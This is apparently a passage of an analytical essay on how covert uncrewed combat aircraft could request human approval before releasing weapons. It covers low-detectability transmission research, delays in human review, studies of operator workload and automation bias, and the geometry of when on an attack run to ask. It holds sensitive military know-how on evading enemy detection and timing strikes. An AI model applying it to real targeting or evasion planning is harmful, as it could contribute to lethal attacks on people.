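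When the sender kept to the limit set by the law, the number of bits it delivered grew as the square root of the duration, and the listener's error rate stayed level. The team had set the power so that the listener would be wrong at least 43 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. When the sender instead transmitted at a constant rate, it delivered far more bits, but the best detector's error rate fell quickly as the transmission went on. A simpler detector that measured only total power did poorly even then, though it detected the constant-rate sender in a separate run at a higher rate. An aircraft facing simple receivers may therefore be able to send more than the theory allows without being detected, but its designers could not count on that.

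The experiment also exposed practical problems that would affect a request. The radios could not produce arbitrarily faint signals, so the sender used rare pulses at secret, random moments. The receiver needed extremely precise timing to find them, so Bali and colleagues used a shared clock and an opening signal that was not covert. A real aircraft could carry an atomic clock instead, but it could not exchange the usual messages to set up a radio link, because those messages would break the limit. The team left over-the-air tests to future work.

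### Models of aircraft that transmit in a hurry

Several groups have applied the theory to uncrewed aircraft. *Optimal Transmit Power and Flying Location for UAV Covert Wireless Communications* (Yan, Hanly and Collings, 2020) models the case closest to a release request. An aircraft watches an area that contains an enemy listener and has to send urgent information to a friendly receiver outside it. The aircraft must stay close enough to get a sharp picture but far enough away that the listener doesn't see it. In the worked examples, it stays between one and three kilometres from the listener, and its message is limited to 200 channel uses.

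Yan and colleagues then calculated the aircraft's best position and power. With its own receiver ten kilometres away, the aircraft did better by flying higher, because height improved its chance of a clear line of sight. The permitted point closest to the receiver was therefore not always the best. Most of the examples favour the aircraft by giving the enemy's receiver a thousand times as much noise as the friendly one. The examples also put the aircraft at a disadvantage, since 200 channel uses would hide only about 14 bits if L were 1, too few even for a position.

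An earlier model, in *Joint Optimization of a UAV's Trajectory and Transmit Power for Covert Communications* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2018), allows unlimited channel uses in every time slot, so a listener who knew the noise level exactly would detect any signal. The aircraft can hide only because the listener is unsure of that level. A time limit of a few seconds changes the problem for both sides, because the aircraft has few channel uses to work with and the listener has little to average over.

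Other models aim to minimise time. In *Covert Multicast in UAV-Enabled Wireless Communication Systems With One-hop and Two-hop Strategies*, Zhang, He and Zhang (2024) looked for the shortest total transmission time that stays within a detection limit. Their aircraft splits its message into blocks and decides at random whether to use each time slot, which confuses the listener but delays the last block. *Age of Information Minimization in UAV-Assisted Covert Communication* (2024) measures how old information is when it arrives, which is closer to what a commander cares about than the number of bits delivered.

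Two models from late 2026 add complications that mostly work against the aircraft. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting UAV Attitude for Covert Communications*, note that earlier studies treat the aircraft as a moving point. A rotary-wing aircraft tilts to accelerate, and its antenna tilts with it, so a manoeuvre that takes it closer to its own receiver can swing the beam towards the enemy. In their simulations, ignoring the tilt overstated how much the aircraft could send covertly, while planning the flight around it recovered some of the loss. A jet banks differently, but an antenna fixed to its body has a similar problem. *Energy-Efficient UAV Covert Communications via Metaheuristic Optimization* (2026) models several listeners who report to a common centre, which combines their reports to decide whether the aircraft is transmitting. The aircraft knows the listeners' positions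 only roughly, and they can also jam it. This resembles a networked air defence more closely than the single listener in most of the theory does.

All of these aircraft studies are mathematical models, with results from calculation or simulation rather than field trials. None includes a person who has to understand the message.

### What a person can judge from each version

Some bits in a request matter far more to the commander than others, although all bits are equally useful in the models. A shorter request is safer for the aircraft but gives the person who must approve the attack less information to examine.

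| Question for the commander | Coordinates and codes | One still image | Ten seconds of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an attack permitted at this place? | Yes, from maps and lists | Yes, if the position comes with it | Yes, if the position comes with it |
| Is the object what the software reported? | No | Often, if the image is sharp enough | Often, with movement as extra evidence |
| Are civilians in the open nearby? | Only the software's own finding | Those visible at that instant | Also whether they are arriving or leaving |
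| Are people inside the buildings? | No | No | Rarely, unless someone goes in or out |

With coordinates alone, the commander can compare the position with the locations of hospitals and friendly troops, or open a recent satellite picture of the place, without the aircraft having to transmit for longer. But the aircraft could carry most of those lists itself, so the commander mainly adds knowledge of what has changed since take-off and a broader judgement of whether the attack makes sense. They can't check the identification. A confidence of 92 per cent comes from the same software that chose the label, and it may report the same figure when it mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher.

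A still image lets the commander disagree with the label, but how well it does so depends on how much ground the image has to cover. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels fits into 100 kilobytes with ordinary compression. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, the image shows an area 300 metres across, but a person is only about two pixels wide. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a person is about five pixels wide, but the area is only 100 metres across. Heavier compression shortens the message by discarding fine detail, which may include the people. Radar can produce images through cloud and at night, but they usually show vehicles and buildings much better than people.

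Video adds movement, such as a turning radar antenna or somebody walking towards the target. Two still images taken ten seconds apart would capture much of this, for example by showing that a lorry had moved. At 1 megabit per second they would take 1.6 seconds to send, compared with 20 seconds for ten seconds of video, but they would miss anyone who crossed the scene between the two images.

The cropped picture seems like the best option because it takes only 10 milliseconds to send on the same link and still lets a person check the object's shape. But the software decides where to crop, and a tight frame around a launcher can leave out a bus parked beside it. The commander would have no way of knowing. The aircraft could add a coarse view of the surroundings with a few thousand more bytes, which would at least show the bus as a shape the commander could ask about.

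A short report can be enough for the commander to refuse, since a position next to a hospital may be sufficient reason, but it is much less often enough for an informed approval. The aircraft could therefore send the report first and a picture only if the commander asks for one. Receiving that request carries almost no risk, but sending the picture requires a second transmission, closer to the target.

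## How long an answer takes

The reply delay runs from the capture of the target image to the arrival of a usable reply, so it includes work that the aircraft does before it transmits. No delays from the test flights have been published, so the table below compares a quick case with a slow one. The transmission times are calculated from the request sizes given earlier and a link speed of 1 megabit per second, and the satellite times are calculated from the speed of light. The other figures are invented round numbers.

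| Part of the reply delay | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the image on board | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Waiting for a link | none | 1 minute |
| Transmitting the request | 0.8 s (one still image) | 20 s (ten seconds of video) |
| Relaying it through a geostationary satellite | 0.24 s | 0.28 s |
| Waiting for a reviewer's attention | none | 4 minutes |
| Human review | 10 s | 2 minutes |
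| Referral to a commander or lawyer | none | 10 minutes |
| Relaying the reply | 0.24 s | 0.28 s |
| Total | about 12 s | about 17 minutes |

A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, and a radio signal takes 0.12 seconds to cover that distance. A request and its reply each travel up to the satellite and back down, which takes 0.48 seconds in total. Near the edge of the satellite's coverage the path is longer, and the total rises to about 0.56 seconds. The satellite therefore adds roughly half a second, which is 4 per cent of the quick total and about 0.05 per cent of the slow one. A satellite in low orbit would save nearly all of that, but a reviewer can take just as long to reach for the mouse. The distance matters more if the two radios have to exchange set-up messages first, because each exchange adds another half second.

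People account for 16 of the 17 minutes in the slow case. Cheater (2007), in *Accelerating the Kill Chain via Future Unmanned Aircraft*, quotes the chief of offensive combat operations at a US air operations centre. He expected that the decision to engage "will probably take longer than all the rest of the cycle combined", however quickly the military could find and track the target. This is one officer's judgement rather than a measurement, but Cheater applies it to newly found targets, which are the most likely to need a request.

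Referral time is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on who has the authority to approve the attack and whether that person is free. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in the war against Iran, the US military's Maven software reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, when this used to take hours or days. The commander's deliberation adds to that time.

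### What simulator experiments measured

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested twelve people on a mission much like the one discussed here. Most were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. They completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events, such as new threats and targets, and one with thirteen. The aircraft flew themselves, but the participants had to change the plans when something went wrong. In three of the four versions of the software, they also had to arm and fire the weapons.

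Cummings and Mitchell separated the time that an aircraft spent waiting into three kinds.

| Why the aircraft was waiting | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was working on its problem | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| The operator had not noticed that it needed attention | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

The proportions are more useful than the times in seconds, because the simulation ran about four times faster than real time, which crowded the events together. The times may also be totals for a session rather than averages for a single episode. Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones, happened because nobody had noticed a problem.

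The busier sessions significantly lengthened the queue and the unnoticed waits, but not the time people spent on a problem once they had started. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that an overloaded reviewer is slow mainly because they start on the request late. A request for weapons release should be harder to overlook than an aircraft that has stopped following its plan, because the request can set off an alarm.

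A reviewer may not answer a request promptly even when an alarm announces it. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes an experiment in which 42 Navy personnel monitored simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles and redirected them in flight, while also answering questions that arrived by chat. They were told to put retargeting first and chat last, but many kept answering chat messages when a missile urgently needed a new target. Those who were still doing so ten seconds after the notification had lower overall scores for speed and accuracy. The correlation was moderate (−0.29), and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because the experiment was not designed to test this. A reviewer in an operations centre would probably also have other messages competing for their attention.

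### How many aircraft one person can answer

Cummings and Mitchell also used their results to correct a formula for the number of vehicles that one person can supervise:

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

NT is how long a vehicle can go without attention, IT is how long the person needs to deal with it, and WT is how long it waits before the person starts. If an aircraft needs attention every ten minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the formula without waiting gives 11 aircraft. A one-minute wait reduces this to six. In the experiment, including the waits lowered the predicted limit by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software, and even the reduced limit is an upper bound.

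Other published estimates range from two to 12 vehicles per operator, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study in which 24 people monitored three to nine simulated road vehicles. The study attributes much of the disagreement to earlier experiments that mixed monitoring with direct intervention. Approving an attack is among the most demanding interventions, so the lower estimates seem the safer guide.

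Plans for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) fall within the same range. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that officials and companies have suggested ratios of three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, and that the US Air Force has not made clear how many it now expects one person to manage. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the service's acquisition office, warned a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. He also said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators, though in that remark he was speaking about the force in general. Unlike the participants in these experiments, a pilot who directs CCAs also has to fly an aircraft and may be under attack.

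Cropsey wants the pilot to face simple, largely intuitive decisions, and designers are working on the displays. For instance, *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes one for managing several uncrewed aircraft from a fighter cockpit. But a display that makes approval effortless also makes it easy to approve an attack without checking it properly, and judging whether an attack is lawful is not always simple.

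### Consent and veto under load

A veto would put a fixed limit on the delay. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's software, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves once they met the programmed conditions, and the operator had 30 seconds before each action to stop them. But a distracted supervisor can easily miss a window that short, and the attack then goes ahead.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements, consent and veto, in 2002, with people supervising up to four simulated aircraft. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that consent had significant advantages over manual control and, in that study, produced the best performance and situational awareness. Results for the veto were mixed, and a follow-up study found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell object that both studies applied one level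 of automation to every task, from navigation to weapons, so nobody can tell which task benefited.

Their own experiment did not reproduce the advantage of consent. The version of their software closest to consent, which recommended changes to the schedule, produced the worst scores in busy sessions. Participants became so absorbed in tidying the future schedule that they neglected the aircraft in front of them. This result is evidence against that planning aid, but it is only weak evidence on whether a person should approve each weapon.

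The errors with weapons are more relevant. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and participants who missed the message could still destroy the target. This happened seven times in the busy sessions and once in the quiet ones. Participants who had only a veto made more of these errors than those using two of the other versions. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. But participants who fired every weapon manually also made more errors than those two groups. With three participants per version, the differences were not statistically significant. The effect of workload is much better supported than the effect of the veto.

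### What hurry does to the answer

Time pressure seems to make people more likely to use planning software. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 participants, mostly MIT students, five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes. The odds that participants would use the automated planner were twice as high in that scenario (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Overall scores did not fall significantly. The participant who scored best under pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough, then reassigned a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

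Relying on software can be a sensible response to a deadline, but it is dangerous when the software is wrong. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes an experiment in which people with an automated aid responded correctly to 88.67 per cent of events, against 83.68 per cent for people without one. The aid was right 88 per cent of the time, so the people who had it did hardly better than the aid alone.

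That is little gain for an aircraft that has broken silence to get a human judgement. If software and an unaided person made independent errors at those rates, both would be wrong in only about 2 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for a reviewer who always follows the software. But the two would disagree in about 24 per cent of cases, and each of those would need a refusal or a longer look.

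Kahn and colleagues tested how military training affects this. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task that 702 young civilians with some university education had done in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed to answer correctly, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials.

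The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested rather than still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the contrast, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also had better reason to trust their first answers, because they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

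People can also distrust software that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns of the reverse case, in which a pilot rushed by a rapid list of targets from a drone may overlook that one of them is a civilian aircraft.

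### Why the average misleads

Suppose a reviewer answers 90 per cent of requests in 30 seconds and refers the rest to a lawyer, which takes ten minutes. The average delay is 87 seconds, although no request takes close to that time. A designer can plan for 30 seconds if nine in ten answers need to arrive on time, but has to plan for ten minutes if nineteen in twenty do.

Delays vary widely even without referrals. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the standard deviation of the queueing time was larger than its mean. Waits can't be negative, so many must have been short and a few very long. Their figures for the time spent on a problem varied less, with a standard deviation about 70 per cent of the mean. If review times average 60 seconds, vary by the same proportion and follow a lognormal distribution (a common choice for response times), half of the reviews finish within 49 seconds. One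 in ten takes more than 1 minute 50 seconds, and one in a hundred takes more than three and a half minutes.

Queues stretch the slow end further. In the simplest textbook model, requests arrive at random and the average wait before the review starts is

$$W_q = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With one-minute reviews, the wait is one minute for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 2 minutes 20 seconds at 70 per cent and nine minutes at 90 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, so the reviews themselves may get worse just as the queue gets longer.

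Delays also tend to occur together. A large raid can fill the satellite channels and send several requests to the same reviewer within a few minutes, and some of those requests will need a lawyer. Measurements from a quiet test range would therefore underestimate the delays, even if the testers recorded the full distribution.

### Ways to get a faster answer

Having a reviewer who knows the mission and is waiting for the request removes most of the delay caused by inattention. The reviewer can study the area and the rules for the attack beforehand, and then only has to judge what is new in the picture. This requires staff, and reviewers who get bored while waiting can lose track of the situation. A reviewer who has spent an hour expecting a missile launcher may also be quicker to conclude that the picture shows one.

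*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a display for switching from one aircraft's camera to another's. It zoomed out to a view from about 12,000 feet over the new area and then back in. This took 7.5 seconds in the fully automatic version, but it helped people decide where to point the new camera. A reviewer who has to switch from another task to a release request may likewise benefit more from a few seconds of orientation than from an instant picture.

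A pre-formatted question saves time by always putting the same information in the same place and asking for a specific judgement, such as whether the object is a launcher and whether anyone is near it. The format can leave out things its designers didn't foresee, so the reviewer needs a way to answer that the question is the wrong one. The format also needs to be tested under a heavy workload. The planning aid that did so badly in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment differed from a more successful version mainly in its shading and recommendations. In quiet sessions people understood that its longer-range warnings were less certain, but under stress they treated all the warnings as equally likely.

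In theory, having several authorised reviewers greatly shortens the queue. If one reviewer is busy 70 per cent of the time with one-minute reviews, adding a second who shares the same queue cuts the average wait from 2 minutes 20 seconds to about 8 seconds. That calculation assumes requests arrive at random. If four aircraft reach the defences together and all ask at once, the last two still wait a minute. Each reviewer also needs the same authority and briefing, and the aircraft must not receive an approval from one and a refusal from the other.

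Software that screens the image first could mark the suspected launcher and possible people nearby. Whether this saves time depends on how much the reviewer checks the software's output. In one experiment Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer on a routing task with more automation because they spent time checking an aid they knew was imperfect. The U.S. Air Force also acknowledges that decision aids can make decisions slower, often without providing the desired accuracy. A reviewer who skips the check answers faster but relies largely on the software's output.

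One compromise is to show the picture without the software's label and have the reviewer record a judgement before revealing the software's conclusion. Kahn and colleagues used this order in their experiment, and some participants still abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But the system would have a record of the disagreement and could require a second look before sending an approval. The second look would add perhaps ten seconds in those cases.

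## When on the approach to ask

An aircraft that asks for approval too late reaches the release point before the reply arrives. If it asks too early, the vehicle in the picture may have driven away before the aircraft can attack it. The window for asking is the range of distances that avoids both errors, and on some approaches no distance does.

### The two limits

Suppose the aircraft flies straight towards the target at speed v and captures the target image at distance D. The release point is at distance R. After the reply delay, τ, the aircraft is vτ closer, and the reply is useful only if the aircraft has not yet passed the release point:

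$$D - v\tau \geq R \quad\text{so}\quad D \geq R + v\tau$$

The aircraft gets to the release point (D − R)/v seconds after it captured the image. The information has to be good enough at that moment, so this time can't exceed the validity time, T:

$$\frac{D-R}{v} \leq T \quad\text{so}\quad D \leq R + vT$$

The aircraft therefore has to ask somewhere between R + vτ and R + vT. The window is v(T − τ) wide, so on a direct approach it exists only if the reply delay is shorter than the validity time.

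For example, an aircraft might fly at 250 metres per second and release its weapon 30 kilometres from the target, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second in a direction that may change. The weapon can search for the vehicle by itself if the vehicle's position is known to within 1 kilometre at release. The vehicle covers that distance in 100 seconds, which is the validity time. The aircraft flies 25 kilometres in that time, so the earliest useful place to ask is 55 kilometres from the target. If the reply takes 40 seconds, the latest is 40 kilometres, which leaves a window of 15 kilometres, or one minute of flight.

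If the reply takes 120 seconds, there is no suitable point on this approach to ask. To have the reply by the release point, the aircraft would have to ask at 60 kilometres, outside the 55-kilometre limit, and when the reply arrived the vehicle could be 1.2 kilometres from where the picture showed it. If the aircraft asks at 55 kilometres, the reply arrives 5 kilometres past the release point and the information is just as old.

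A 120-second reply is too slow at any speed, because the condition compares only the two times. Speed does change where the window falls. At 200 metres per second, the window for a 40-second reply runs from 50 to 38 kilometres, so a slower aircraft has to ask closer to the target.

The aircraft's sensor can shorten the window further. If the camera gives a recognisable picture only from 45 kilometres, the aircraft has 20 seconds in which to ask rather than 60. If it has to come within 35 kilometres, there is no window, even though the reply delay and the validity time haven't changed. The distances are also measured when the picture is taken, so an aircraft that then waits a minute for a free link transmits 15 kilometres closer to the target than the formula suggests.

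In *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, an essay from the late 1990s, Bookstaber imagines an uncrewed aircraft that climbs out of low flight and opens its weapon bays ten seconds from an enemy radar bunker, and only then does an operator authorise the release. The whole exchange would have to fit into those ten seconds, but even the quick case in the earlier table of delays took 12. This is a little more plausible than the comparison suggests, because a radar aircraft has already found the bunker and sent its exact position to the operators, who would only have to confirm a known target.

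### Early or late in the window

If the reply takes 40 seconds, the aircraft can ask at any distance between 55 and 40 kilometres. The table compares the two ends of this range, assuming that the enemy's receiver is beside the target and that the aircraft's antenna transmits equally strongly towards it from both.

| | Asking at 55 km | Asking at 40 km |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted power, compared with 40 km | 53% | 100% |
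| Time from request to release | 100 s | 40 s |
| Furthest the vehicle can have moved by release | 1 km | 400 m |
| Longest reply delay the aircraft can tolerate | 100 s | 40 s |

Intercepted power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver at the target picks up a request from 40 kilometres 1.9 times as strongly as one from 55. The difference matters only if the receiver is near its detection limit. A receiver that can detect the request from 200 kilometres will detect it from either distance. If the receiver is 20 kilometres in front of the target, directly under the approach, the distances become 35 and 20 kilometres and the later request is three times as strong.

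Asking early reduces surprise, because an enemy who intercepts the request gets an extra minute of warning before the release. A minute is probably not enough for a launcher crew to pack up and leave, but a radar crew could use it to search the right part of the sky.

An early request has a much better chance of getting an answer in time. Suppose the total reply delay follows the same lognormal distribution as the review times in the earlier example, with a mean of 60 seconds. A reply arrives before the release point 87 per cent of the time if the aircraft sends its request at 55 kilometres, and 37 per cent of the time if it sends it at 40. A designer who knows only that replies "usually take 40 seconds" should hesitate to plan on asking late in the window.

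But the early request leaves the commander's information 60 seconds older at release. The ground station can reduce this problem a little by approving the attack when the aircraft is at 45 kilometres, checking other sources for another minute, and cancelling the approval if something changes. However, the commander needs another source to do this, and can't tell whether the silent aircraft received the cancellation.

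Asking near 55 kilometres looks like the better choice for a lone vehicle in open country, but the extra minute is harder to justify near a road or a village.

### How long the target stays where it was

The validity time often rests on a guess about what the enemy will do. If the vehicle in the example drives at 20 metres per second rather than 10, the validity time falls to 50 seconds and the window shrinks to 2.5 kilometres. At 25 metres per second, an ordinary speed on a main road, the window shrinks to a single point.

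A parked launcher's position stays valid until its crew leaves, and the attacker can badly misjudge when that will be. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners believed that Iraqi Scud crews would need half an hour to pack up after firing. According to Time's *Iraq*, some crews took shortcuts and left in as little as six minutes. Suppose an aircraft photographs the launcher just after it fires. At 250 metres per second and with a release point at 30 kilometres, a half-hour validity time allows a request from up to 480 kilometres away, while six minutes allows only 120. The slow case in the earlier table, with a reply after 17 minutes, requires asking at 285 kilometres, which is within the limit based on the planners' estimate but well beyond the six-minute limit.

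The same comparison applies when the times are hours rather than seconds. In December 1998, the US government considered firing cruise missiles at a house in Kandahar where intelligence placed Osama bin Laden for the night. The ships could fire within a few hours of receiving target data, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004). One official recalled hearing that the military was worried about the hours since the last sighting, and that this had convinced everyone the strike was too likely to fail. Other participants were more concerned about unreliable intelligence and the risk of killing or injuring perhaps 300 people. Later intelligence appeared to show that bin Laden had left before the missiles would have arrived. The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations knew this and still thought the strike had been worth attempting, so officials can disagree about how old information can be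 and still justify a strike.

The running example has left out the weapon's own flight. At an average of 300 metres per second, the weapon needs 100 seconds to cover the last 30 kilometres, and the vehicle can move another kilometre in that time. The example works only because the weapon can search for it. If the weapon flies to fixed coordinates and has to arrive within 1 kilometre of the vehicle, its flight uses up the entire validity time and no reply could be fast enough. For such a weapon, the condition becomes

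$$\tau + t_w < T$$

where t_w is the weapon's flight time.

### Ways to gain time

Each second saved on the reply widens the window by 250 metres. Cutting the reply from 120 seconds to 40 makes an impossible request possible, with 15 kilometres to spare. But keeping a reviewer ready takes staff time, and a shorter look at the picture makes the review less accurate. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers in an area with daily attacks mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. A commander with ten seconds and one still image could easily make a similar mistake.

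A longer-ranged weapon moves the window outwards without widening it. With a release point at 60 kilometres, the aircraft can ask between 85 and 70 kilometres from the target. An enemy beside the target then receives less than half as much power from the earliest request as with the shorter-ranged weapon, but a 120-second reply still arrives 20 seconds too late. The weapon also flies for 200 seconds rather than 100, so the vehicle can move 2 kilometres during the flight and the weapon has to search a larger area. A faster weapon would avoid this, but it would probably cost more and may take up more of a small weapons bay.

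Waiting for the reply outside the defences does not create a window either. It keeps the aircraft from overshooting the release point, but it uses up validity time without bringing the aircraft any closer. If the aircraft circles where it asked until the reply arrives and then flies in, the information is τ + (D − R)/v seconds old at release. With a 40-second reply, the aircraft could wait no more than 45 kilometres from the vehicle, closer than the 55 kilometres from which it could have asked on a direct approach, and with a 120-second reply no distance works.

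Waiting is more useful against a target that will stay put. The flight to the release point from 150 kilometres away takes eight minutes. If a launcher will remain parked for ten minutes, the aircraft can wait two minutes for a reply and still release in time. Waiting uses fuel and keeps the aircraft in the air longer, and at that distance the aircraft probably needs target data from another source.

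*Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) proposed that bombers attacking mobile missile launchers patrol outside Chinese airspace until a controller authorised them to launch a weapon that flew at eight times the speed of sound, covering 150 kilometres in about a minute. Radar on satellites or stealthy drones would keep tracking the launcher and send the weapon updates in flight. Near the target, the weapon would drop four smaller ones, which would find the launcher by themselves. The human would therefore approve an attack on a radar track, and software would pick out the vehicle. The Air Force still had to develop and test this technology at the time.

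An aircraft that has already found its target inside the defences could withdraw, ask from a safer distance and come back. Suppose it takes the picture at 50 kilometres and flies out to 150 to ask. The intercepted power is one-ninth of what it would be at 50 kilometres. But the aircraft has to approach the defences twice, and the flight takes 400 seconds out and another 480 back to the release point. Even if the reply is instant, the picture is almost 15 minutes old at release, and a target vehicle could be nearly 9 kilometres away. The aircraft can look for the target again on its return, but then its software decides whether this is the target that the commander approved. That is fairly easy for a bridge or a concrete bunker, but for one lorry among many, the software makes much of the judgement that the request was meant to obtain from a human.

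### Weapons that can change course

If people can redirect a weapon in flight, they can use its flight time to decide. Suppose the aircraft asks at 55 kilometres, has no answer at the release point and releases the weapon anyway. A reply that takes 120 seconds arrives 20 seconds into the weapon's flight, leaving 80 seconds to call off the attack. This works on an approach that otherwise had no window for a decision, but only by changing the rule. The aircraft releases the weapon without approval and the human can only veto the attack, so if the link fails, the weapon hits the target.

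Designers could reverse the default so that the weapon flies into empty ground unless it receives an approval. Every refusal or lost message would then waste a weapon, and the explosion would alert the defenders. Someone would also have to find the empty ground beforehand.

Operators already redirect weapons after an approved release, which is called "shift cold". On 9 September 2015, an uncrewed coalition aircraft attacked a checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria. The BBC's *How "shift cold" works* recounts that a motorcycle approached while the weapon was in the air, and the operators steered the weapon into an empty field.

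Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic and International Humanitarian Law* explains that the practice mainly suits laser-guided weapons, because crews usually program a satellite-guided bomb's point of impact before release. It also requires someone to watch live video unimpaired by clouds or limited bandwidth, know how valuable the target is, and judge the danger at the new point of impact. Flight times range from under 30 seconds to over a minute. A longer flight gives the operator more time to react, but it also gives civilians more time to arrive. Under American doctrine, the technique is "a procedure of last resort", and planners should not present it to decision-makers as a way to reduce civilian harm.

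Redirection is therefore a poor substitute for an earlier decision, particularly for a silent aircraft, which would have to transmit the live video. A warning can also come too late to use. In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul had already launched a missile at a car when the CIA warned that civilians were probably in the area. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the missile hit seconds later, killing ten people, seven of them children.

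Cruise missiles have more time. The Block IV Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link that lets operators reprogram it in flight, according to the U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile*. The U.S. Naval Institute (2005) imagined one missile of a salvo circling on the way to its own target, then flying over and photographing a target that had already been hit. Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk* describes a similar, later test by the Navy and the manufacturer, Raytheon, in which a missile from the destroyer USS Gridley sent a photograph to fleet headquarters and circled until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new target.

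These missiles still have to transmit, which warns the defenders. *Raytheon Demos Tomahawk Block IV Communications Upgrades* (Defense Mirror, 2014) describes another test in which the missile stayed in contact throughout its flight and kept reporting its position. Because the missile exchanges messages instead of the aircraft, the attacker is more likely to lose a missile than an aircraft to interception.

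Loitering munitions, which are single-use aircraft that carry a warhead and search for a target, can wait longer still. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022) gives their flight times as dozens of minutes to potentially hours. A loitering munition can keep its target in view while the commander decides, so a slow reply matters less. But munitions with long endurance are usually slow and carry small warheads. CUTLASS, a propeller-driven Israeli design that Bookstaber describes, carries a 35-pound warhead. It searches for radars and missile launchers by itself, then requests its operator's approval.

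### A second sensor

If another aircraft or a satellite keeps watching the vehicle, the attacker no longer has to rely on the position in the original request. With an update every ten seconds, the vehicle can move only 100 metres between updates. The attacker could ask from 100 kilometres, wait 120 seconds for the reply and fly on to the release point, receiving updates all the way. The intercepted power would be less than a third of that at 55 kilometres. In theory, this is the best remedy, because it removes the position limit without requiring anyone to act faster.

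The second aircraft has to survive near the target, though, and if it uses radar, it emits signals too. It also has to follow the right vehicle. Vick and colleagues noted that the wide-area radars of 2002 could detect moving vehicles but could barely distinguish military from civilian ones. If the launcher drives under a bridge beside a fuel lorry, the radar may follow the lorry when they come out, and the commander's approval then leads to an attack on the wrong vehicle. For operations like those in Kosovo, Vick and colleagues therefore proposed that a combat aircraft drop a small drone to circle the target at low altitude and send back detailed pictures. Controllers could then check the identification, but the drone adds another transmitter close to the target.

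The attacking aircraft may be able to do some of this itself. A passive camera can track the vehicle's position during the approach without emitting anything, as long as clouds and hills don't block its view. But the commander still knows only what the first picture showed.

### When the target stays and the approval expires

Other facts in a request may change before the target's position does. In April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the first bomb was in the air. NATO's commander said that the pilot noticed the train with less than a second to go. A German analyst argued that the crew had considerably longer. A committee reviewing the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, concluded that even on his figures they probably had less than 7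 or 8 seconds. The crew then attacked the bridge again with the train still on it, although the reasons for attacking an empty bridge did not automatically justify attacking one with a train on it. The committee was divided over whether the second attack was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

The area a picture covers limits how long "nobody is nearby" can be relied on. The still image in the earlier example was 300 metres across. A person outside the frame would need at least 100 seconds to walk to the middle at 1.5 metres per second, but a car at 15 metres per second would need only ten, less than the 12 seconds a reply takes in the quick case. To show every car that could arrive within 100 seconds, the picture would have to be 3 kilometres across. At the same level of detail, it would contain 100 times as much data and take 80 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second.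 A coarser picture of the same area could be sent in 0.8 seconds, but each car would be only a pixel or two.

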